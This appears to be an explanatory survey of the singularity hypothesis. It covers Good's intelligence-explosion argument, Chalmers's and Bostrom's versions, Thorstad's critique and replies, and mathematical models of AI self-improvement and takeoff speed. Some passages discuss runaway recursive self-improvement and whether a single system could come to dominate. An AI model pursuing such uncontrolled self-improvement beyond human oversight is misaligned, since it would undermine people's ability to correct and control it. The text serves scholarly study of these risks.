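# The singularity hypothesis as an account of how superintelligence arises, and its critics

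## What the singularity hypothesis claims about how superintelligence arises

According to the singularity hypothesis, superintelligence will arise through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better system, which then does the same. People may still do part of the work. Superintelligence means, roughly, an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field that matters to them. On this account, each generation of AI systems will improve AI faster or better than the last, and their intelligence will grow at an accelerating pace, called an intelligence explosion, until it causes a sharp break in human history.

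The term "singularity" predates the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress as approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", though von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, not machines smarter than people. Alan Turing came closer to the idea in 1951, when he wrote that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, credits the intelligence explosion to the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1959 and named it in 1965.

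### Good's argument

Good had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the sentence that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Most of the paper is about the brain, because he thought that designers would first have to understand human thought better. The argument for an explosion takes up only a few lines, and it runs as follows:

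1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. Intelligence therefore runs away from the human level, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make.

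Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers sometimes omit this condition when they quote him.

There is a small gap between steps 3 and 4, because a machine that designs better than people do cannot necessarily design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers closed the gap forty-five years later in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that a machine that outdoes people at design can produce something better than the best machine people could produce. If people built the machine, it can therefore design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

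Good's few lines describe a sequence of improving machines but don't specify how large the improvements are or how much time passes between them. Suppose one machine is ten points better than its designer on some scale, the next is five points better, the next two and a half, and so on, halving each time. Every machine improves on the last, as Good requires, but the sequence never reaches twenty points above its starting level. An explosion therefore requires a further claim about rates, and much of the later dispute is about that claim.

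Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry, a prediction that has proved much more accurate.

### What Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom made of it

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wide public. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay better known as *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected rapid change afterwards, by analogy with the advantage people have over other animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. An intellect that ran such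 trials at far higher speed would repeat that jump, and would create still more intelligent entities sooner. Vinge thought the old ways of predicting human affairs would stop working beyond that point.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, of which AI was only one. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, or large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He argued especially for networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification. He judged this route probably much easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings.

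Vinge also distinguished between a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is equivalent to a human mind but runs very fast, and a "strongly" superhuman mind, which is better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, however fast, would add up to any human insight.

Chalmers recast this distinction as one between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. In a speed explosion, machines of human-level intelligence design faster processors and then run on them. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the designers' working time, the first takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In an intelligence explosion, the designers themselves become more intelligent. Either could occur without the other. Chalmers made the intelligence explosion, which was Good's version,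 the core meaning of "singularity". He set aside a looser meaning, any fast technical change with unpredictable results, and a stricter one in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

He then rebuilt the argument as three premises. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person; soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person; and soon after that there will be superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. The conclusion therefore depends partly on nobody deciding to stop.

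The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but avoided the word "singularity", which in his view had picked up too many meanings and an air of techno-utopian prophecy. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) begins the process with a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own architecture. It would do so at first largely by trial and error and with its programmers' help, and later by understanding its own workings. Such a system might be below the human level in most respects but especially good at programming and AI research. This is a much weaker starting requirement than Good's, which was a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual task.

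Bostrom also described a "crossover", the point at which the system takes over from human engineers most of the work of improving itself. After that, any gain in its ability also adds to the effort behind the next improvement. He expected the passage from human level to superintelligence to be quick, comparing it to a train that does not stop at "Humanville Station", but he did not rule out a slow one. Like Vinge, he allowed for other routes to superintelligence, including copying a brain into software, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations.

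### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

The singularity hypothesis has many versions, so a critic needs a definite claim to assess. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), Eden, Moor and colleagues reviewed the existing accounts and found that they disagreed about causes, consequences, dates and even whether the singularity was an event or a period, but that all of them involved acceleration and discontinuity. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) uses these shared features in a three-part definition. A singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity, predicts that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and predicts that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

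The quantity varies from author to author. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book made the singularity famous, extends the trend in computations per second per dollar. Unlike Good's argument, his does not depend on machines designing machines. Others have used economic output or the flow of energy. In the version discussed here, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows through recursive self-improvement. The break comes when the human future depends mainly on agents far more intelligent than people. Thorstad cites two advocates who set the minimum for such agents at a hundred to a thousand times the human level.

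"Accelerating" can mean several things. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so that the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth that levels off may look exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Take four invented quantities, one of each type, all starting at 1 and all reaching 2 after two years:

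| Type of growth | Start | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 4 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 11 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | – |
| Levelling off at 10 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 10 |

How quickly exponential growth would produce superintelligence depends on the rate. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most authors therefore have something faster in mind. In one of Bostrom's illustrative models, the system doubles its capacity in 7.5 months after the crossover, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. Bostrom does not expect literal infinity. Physical limits would eventually stop the growth, as Chalmers also accepts,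 and the claim is only that these limits lie far above the human level.

The hypothesis depends heavily on growth being "sustained". In the table, the exponential quantity and the one that levels off are almost the same for three years, but by year 20 the first is just over a thousand and the second is ten. Thorstad's real-world example is population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, on a curve that economists model as exponential or even hyperbolic. A well-known 1960 model extended the curve and predicted an infinite population in 2026. In the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites, population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

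### Three claims that often travel together

People who argue about the singularity tend to conflate the claims that superintelligence is possible, that AI will speed up AI research, and that an intelligence explosion will follow.

Someone can believe that minds far above the human level are possible and still expect them to arrive after a century of ordinary engineering, or by one of the biological routes. Wikipedia's article on superintelligence likewise notes that a superintelligence may or may not come from an intelligence explosion. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that artificial agents may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth in intelligence that the hypothesis predicts.

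The claim that AI will speed up AI research is fairly modest. In 1993, Vinge could point to design software and symbolic mathematics programs that reduced tedious work, and these could be explained without a theory of the singularity. If an AI system makes researchers twice as productive, its successor will not necessarily make them four times as productive. The remaining problems may be harder, or some step in the work, such as building a chip factory, may take as long as it did before.

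An intelligence explosion requires the gain from each round of improvement to feed into the next strongly enough to keep growth accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. An observed speed-up is therefore not much evidence for an explosion by itself, since growth that later levels off can also accelerate at first.

The hypothesis requires AI to take over a good part of the work of improving AI. Otherwise, there is no self-sustaining feedback loop. When Vinge imagined a world in which the singularity fails to happen, he described hardware performance starting to level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work needed for further progress. He thought the result would look like a golden age but would also be an end of progress.

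### Superintelligence as a comparison

Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparing machines with people. To count as superintelligent, a system has to think far better than they do in "virtually all domains of interest". The same comparison appears in the other accounts. Good measures his machine against the cleverest person. Chalmers uses the average person for one threshold and the most intelligent person for the next. Thorstad says advocates expect a future in which machines leave "unmodified humans" far behind.

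Another version of Bostrom's definition, which Wilks (2019) quotes in slides for a Gresham College lecture, compares superintelligence with "the best current human minds". The word "current" fixes the human standard at its present level. Without it, the standard would rise or fall with people's abilities. Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. Whether that score counts towards the human standard depends on whether people may use their computers in the comparison. If people instead lost skills, an unchanged machine would be further above them than before.

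In the classic accounts, people mostly start, hasten or stop the development of machine intelligence. Vinge argues that competition makes the singularity unavoidable if it is possible at all, because a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. Chalmers lists human refusal among his "defeaters", the conditions that could prevent a singularity, and Bostrom expects researchers and money to flow into any project that nears the human level. These accounts usually treat human intelligence as fixed. The main exception is Vinge's amplification route, in which people themselves become more capable.

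One objection to this account is that the gains from self-improvement may shrink, stall or hit a bottleneck well before any explosion. Another is that it leaves out how people change. Their abilities, their reliance on AI and their decisions to build or refuse it also shift, and these help determine whether anything comes to count as superintelligence.

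## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Good did not say how much each machine would improve on the last, and both Chalmers and Bostrom tried to do so. Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately better machines. Bostrom offered a formula for the speed of progress and gave reasons to expect that speed to be high. Thorstad thinks neither defence succeeds, and he gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow as fast, or for as long, as the singularity hypothesis requires.

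### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010) starts with the first machine that is more intelligent than any person. He calls it AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and he uses the gap between them to define a "significant" step. The argument then runs:

1. If there is a machine more intelligent than any person, there is an AI₁.
2. Each machine in the series will create a significantly more intelligent successor, unless something keeps it from using its abilities.
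3. If the series continues, it eventually reaches superintelligence.
4. So if there is a machine more intelligent than any person, superintelligence will follow unless something prevents it.

The first premise is true by definition, and the third follows from simple arithmetic if a "significant" step means a fixed percentage. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second. Chalmers supports it with his "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

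The outcome depends heavily on the thesis. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, intelligence soon levels off, as the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out shrinking steps, because every step must be at least as large as the first. That is correct, but it leaves open whether steps of that size will keep coming, and he accepts that a critic can still ask this.

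In his short positive case for the thesis, he expects a 10 percent rise in the relevant abilities to bring breakthroughs that make the next rise larger than 10 percent. As evidence he compares Turing with an average person. He suggests that their design abilities differed relatively little, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity, and he weakens the thesis to make it easier to defend. It has to hold only for some type of machine that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also shows that the argument can do without the word "intelligence". It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps its possessor build systems with more of that ability, and a link between that ability and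 others that people care about.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's account, as Thorstad sets it out, divides the problem into two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If optimization power stays high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough, an intelligence explosion occurs.

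How explosive the growth in a system's intelligence is depends on how the effort put into improving it and its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, change. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I*, which is exponential growth and may be quite slow. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², which is hyperbolic growth. Bostrom's illustration in which intelligence reaches infinity after 18 months assumes that recalcitrance falls in this way.

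Bostrom bases his assumption that recalcitrance falls on Moore's law, the historical doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years. He supposes that hardware and software together have doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, with roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so if the effort behind each doubling stayed the same, the effort per unit, or recalcitrance, must have halved each time.

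Thorstad also collects five more specific reasons from *Superintelligence* for expecting low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI is a copy of a brain, its makers could quickly simplify it or add copies of other brains. Developers could expand a system's knowledge, for example by training it on the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more and better hardware. Current systems might be only one software insight short of superintelligence. Finally, a system with good enough general reasoning could use it to improve its own design.

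### The burden of proof

Thorstad first argues that the singularity hypothesis needs strong support because it has a low prior probability, meaning that it is implausible before considering the specific evidence. Long periods of accelerating growth are unusual, and the hypothesis requires such growth to last at least until machines exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. He thinks people should place little confidence in the hypothesis until its defenders supply many excellent reasons for it.

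Some replies address whether the possibility of a singularity deserves study. Chalmers holds that even a 1 percent chance of one in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise defends discussing the risk even for readers who think the probability is very low. Someone can accept this and still agree with Thorstad, since a possibility can be worth studying even if we shouldn't believe it will happen.

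In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought reply more directly, distinguishing a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments behind it and faces weaker objections, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. The distinction affects the burden of proof, because a claim of growth through several orders of magnitude needs far more support than a claim of a few years of much faster progress. Thorstad's demand is reasonable for the first claim, which is the one he set out to assess, but it doesn't automatically apply to the second.

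### Ideas become harder to find

Research productivity is the progress obtained from a fixed amount of research input. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. He cites three cases:

- **Drugs:** the number of new medicines approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
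- **Crops:** between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent after inflation, yet growth in yields per acre fell by 15 percent.
- **Computer chips:** research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law survived only because the industry put in vastly more labour and money.

The drug figures are the weakest evidence about ideas themselves, because approvals also depend on what regulators require. The chip figures are the most relevant, since a self-improving AI system would need better chips, among other things.

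Thorstad grants that artificial researchers might avoid part of the decline in research productivity. Human scientists have to master a growing body of knowledge before they can add to it, and machines are good at retaining large amounts of knowledge. But he thinks the underlying difficulty is that the problems left after the easy discoveries are harder for any researcher. Even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

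The chip figures show how this compounding works and why it need not stop an explosion. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014. The effort behind each doubling rose eighteen-fold over that period, or about 14 percent with each doubling. At this rate, ten doublings multiply capacity about a thousandfold, and the tenth takes a little over three times as much work as the first. If improved AI systems can supply the extra work, a short, large jump remains possible despite falling productivity. Thorstad himself says that falling productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only somewhat beyond current knowledge.

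The same comparison applies to a longer series of improvements. Going by the chip figures, self-improvement would accelerate if each doubling of capacity increased useful research by more than 14 percent, and slow down if the increase were smaller. Research productivity can therefore fall continuously while progress gets faster. Thorstad notes that some advocates already include declining productivity in their models. His evidence refutes the idea that each improvement will be as easy as the last, which Bostrom's argument from Moore's law assumes. But it does not show that the extra difficulty outweighs the extra researchers, and figures for chips are weak evidence about how hard it is to find better learning algorithms.

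### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The steps that cannot be sped up limit how fast a whole process can go. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up and the rest cannot, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. He thinks both algorithms and hardware might limit AI progress in this way. Computer scientists have worked on search methods and neural networks for a long time, so some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. Better hardware depends on mines, factories and power supplies, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

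These are good reasons to doubt an explosion that takes hours or days, which Bostrom treats as a serious possibility. They are much weaker reasons to doubt a milder acceleration, such as a tenfold speedup, which would still be very fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace, which he thinks could be dangerous. He is closer to Thorstad on the most extreme growth, because he expects it to be limited by the minimum time each round of improvement takes.

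Thorstad begins his discussion of physical limits with chips. Packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy and produces more heat. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects begin to interfere. He accepts that engineers may find ways around some of these limits, but expects growth to slow while they look.

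Nobody in the dispute seems to deny that limits exist, but they disagree about where the limits lie. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human cognition is near the physical maximum, and says it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper bound. He also expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. This is a fair reply to the claim that physics rules out superintelligence, but a system can stop improving long before it reaches the limits of physics. Ord lists several lower ceilings, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and gaps in the training data. An explosion might also stall because of a defect in the system that started it.

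Ord adds that a model of explosive growth can be useful even if growth has a ceiling. If growth flattens only after rising by many orders of magnitude, the model may describe most of the rise well. Physical limits therefore rule out infinite growth, which hardly anyone defends, but whether one of the lower ceilings would stop AI before superintelligence is an open question. The end of Moore's law would not settle it, since the law concerns only one way of making better computers.

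### Choosing a scale for intelligence

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. For chess and Go, the measure was the Elo rating, a score based on a player's wins and losses.

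He makes the same point with transistors. The best circuits had 3,500 of them in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in step with hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which many people would find hard to believe. If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in hardware.

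Ord replies that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. With the usual constants, each additional 400 Elo points multiplies those odds by ten. A chess program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. Both descriptions fit the same games, and Ord doubts that either is clearly the right one.

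This removes chess and Go as evidence that intelligence grows slowly, but it doesn't make them evidence of fast growth. The other fields in the survey raise similar questions. For example, performance measured as a percentage of correct answers can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100 percent however good the method becomes.

Sceptics have used the same fact about scales to attack the singularity. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports an argument by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that growth which looks exponential on one measure may look linear on another, such as its logarithm. Chalmers had already conceded that for any scale on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to scales that match people's intuitive judgements about what counts as much more intelligent. The philosopher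 Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too centred on human beings. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

Ord shows that some conclusions hold even when the scale changes. If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so taking logarithms can't remove a true mathematical singularity, but other changes of scale can. For example, as a system approaches perfect reliability, the average time it works before making a mistake goes to infinity, while the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100 percent. Ord similarly warns about the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that rates AI systems by how long a task they can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but the system might still lack creativity or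 the ability to go on learning.

Thorstad is right to ask what "a thousand times as intelligent" means, and advocates who use such figures should explain them. But the lack of an agreed scale for intelligence does not count against self-improvement. Whether AI systems speed up their own development depends on how much useful research they do, and researchers can study that without giving the systems an intelligence score. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require a score either, because it compares machines' performance with people's.

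### Turing and Moore's law as evidence

Thorstad has two objections to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. First, it generalises from one moment in the history of computing to a long series of later ones. Second, that moment was especially favourable, because researchers in Turing's day had not yet used up the easy ideas or run short of materials and money. A sceptic can therefore accept that early progress was out of proportion to the effort and still expect later progress to slow.

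The other objection is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could replace intelligence with design ability throughout, as his weakened argument allows, but then the Turing example fits badly. It is not clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that his own lead in design ability was small, given what he produced.

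Walsh (2016) argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. For example, a system that learns to prove theorems has not learned to improve its learning algorithm. He observed that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves and that human researchers had worked hard for each advance.

That observation is now out of date. Ord lists cases in which AI has found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code of new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. Walsh's distinction is still sound, however, because these cases show that AI can do some design work but not that better systems do proportionately more of it. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, reviewed Walsh's six arguments and reached similar conclusions,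 but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. Walsh did not deny that machines might become more intelligent than people, but he doubted that runaway growth would follow.

Thorstad's objections to the Turing example seem to remove the evidence for the proportionality thesis without refuting it. Chalmers can still claim that superintelligence will arise if design ability keeps growing in proportion to intelligence for enough generations, but he has not shown that design ability will keep growing this way.

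Thorstad first criticizes Bostrom's specific reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He agrees that brain copies, more training data and better hardware could all improve a system, but he sees no reason to expect the improvement to be rapid and sustained enough to produce superintelligence. Humanity's collective knowledge already includes the Library of Congress, he argues, and that knowledge has helped people only to a limited extent. (The comparison is not entirely fair, since no single person has read the whole library.) He regards the missing software insight and the turn to general reasoning as restatements of the hope behind the hypothesis, with no evidence that either will happen.

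Thorstad's most important objection concerns Moore's law. Bostrom assumed that the capacity of AI systems had doubled every 18 months while the effort behind this stayed roughly constant. Thorstad argues that intelligence did not double whenever hardware did, and that the effort behind each hardware doubling rose eighteen-fold.

Rising research effort alone does not support Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance has been increasing. Bostrom's formula uses effort per unit of improvement, while the eighteen-fold figure is effort per doubling. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as much capacity as a doubling in 1971, so the effort per unit fell steeply. If chip capacity stands in for intelligence in Bostrom's formula, the corrected figures give growth proportional to about *I* to the power 1.8, instead of *I*². Any power above 1 produces hyperbolic growth. This rough calculation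 is not a forecast, because it assumes that research effort rises in step with chip capacity and ignores the factories and money that chip-making also needs.

His case against Bostrom therefore depends mainly on the claim that intelligence lags behind hardware. That claim depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence and partly on a factual question, how much more useful research a doubling of computing power would produce. Twice as many chips could run twice as many artificial researchers, even if none of them were cleverer. The gain would be much smaller if those researchers mostly duplicated one another's work or spent their time waiting for experiments to finish.

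### What a weaker version would establish

Recent defenders have mostly given up the most dramatic scenarios. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an unsigned abstract published by the AI & Humanity Lab, assesses the philosophers' criticisms. It concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson go further, arguing that the strong version also deserves serious attention. They support this position with evidence about progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model. Kirk-Giannini (2025) summarized their view as being that there are more good arguments for the hypothesis, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume.

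Thorstad's five reasons do little to weaken the case for the weaker version. Diminishing productivity and bottlenecks take time, or many rounds of improvement, to have their full effect. Physical limits may be far away, and the problem of scale hardly affects a claim about faster research. The main question about this version is how much it implies.

Thorstad and the defenders disagree about the consequences for safety. He approves of arguing that AI threatens human survival without relying on the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks those who make such arguments have more to explain. If AI improves more slowly, rival projects have time to catch up and society has time to react, so it is harder to see how a single system could come to dominate. If the resulting systems are less powerful, they also have to explain how such systems could threaten human survival. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's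 claim that the weak version is nearly as worrying implies that these gaps are small. Ord's tenfold example gives them some support, because a decade's progress in a year would leave much less time to react than Thorstad supposes.

Whether a limited jump in intelligence would produce superintelligence depends on where it starts and how superintelligence is defined. A single large jump from near the human level might meet Bostrom's definition, which requires only that a system greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. The same system could still fall far short of Chalmers's standard, which is to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

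## Mathematical models of self-improving AI

Whether self-improvement speeds up, keeps a steady pace or fades depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Researchers have described this dependence with equations since at least 1985. The equations can't be used to determine whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because their results depend on assumed numbers, but they help identify which numbers matter.

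### Growth that feeds on itself

Most of the models build on one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is an AI system's ability, on whatever measure the modeller chooses, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k scales this speed, and the exponent r determines how strongly it depends on present ability. If r is 0, the speed does not depend on A, and growth is linear. If r is 1/2, quadrupling A only doubles the speed. If r is 1, the speed is proportional to A, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and growth is hyperbolic.

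In this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Second doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | Thousandfold growth after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 3.5 years | 20 years | never |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
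| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | just under 2 years | 2 years |

For r = 2 and a starting level of 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − kt). If the curve reaches infinity at 18 months, as in Bostrom's illustration, then A = 18/(18 − t), with t in months. Ability has doubled by month 9 and reaches a thousand times its starting level at about month 17.98.

Thorstad, however, reports that ability in Bostrom's illustration doubles after only 7.5 months. The likely explanation is that people keep helping. At the crossover, the system and its human developers contribute equally. If the human effort then stays constant while the system's own effort grows with A, the equation becomes:

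dA/dt = aA(1 + A)

The 1 in the brackets represents human effort and the A represents the system's. Bostrom supposed that human effort alone would double ability every 18 months, which makes the constant *a* about 0.0385 per month. That value reproduces both the 7.5-month doubling and the infinite ability at month 18. The human contribution shortens the first doubling but soon becomes negligible.

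### Where the exponent comes from

An exponent chosen for illustration is not evidence, so recent models derive r from the economics of research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces them to an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Its symbols mean the following:

- **A** is the level of technology. In the AI models it is usually the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power.
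- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** (lambda), which is at most 1, describes how well research divides among more researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.
- **β** (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, a team of fixed size makes half the percentage progress per year once A has risen fourfold.

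With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, progress is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to population growth, which supplies more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people and do all of it, and let C be the computing power available to run them. Then the amount of research labour is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives:

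dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C constant, this has the same form as the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers each improvement provides outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one. In the table, a thousandfold gain takes under six years when λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, which makes the exponent r 1.2, and twenty years when the two values are swapped, which makes it 0.8.

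Because A measures efficiency here, the model describes researchers who grow in number but not in intelligence. Ord says "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for the result. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence and would presumably do so where that brought larger gains.

The lower bound may still leave a system short of superintelligence. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord points out that even with unlimited computing power, performance might level off in fields where no such check exists. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter raised a related question in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), asking whether the inhabitants of a simulated world could notice an explosion if everything in it sped up uniformly.

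### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Historical data can be used to estimate the ratio λ/β. When research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as input. For example, if input doubled every two years while efficiency doubled every year, λ/β would be 2. The ratio is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so it gives the same test for acceleration. Researchers often call this ratio r as well, although its value usually differs from the exponent's.

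Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has published estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put a lot of probability on values above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1. They think the data are poor because researchers have only rough measures of the inputs and outputs of AI research.

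In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident, judging that returns are high enough for progress to accelerate. They conclude that the first systems able to do all AI development could produce far more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power.

Another Forethought analysis, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gives the probability that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself. The probability is about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip designs and technology, and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, and they are useful mainly for showing where Forethought's researchers are most uncertain. They are most uncertain about the software loop, which could run fastest.

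Acceleration could also be modest in size. Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated AI taking over software research while computing power stayed constant. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they conclude that over one year AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times. They rule out thirty times unless AI development changes fundamentally. Because the comparison is with all recent progress, including the part due to more computing power, three years of progress in one year means about six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

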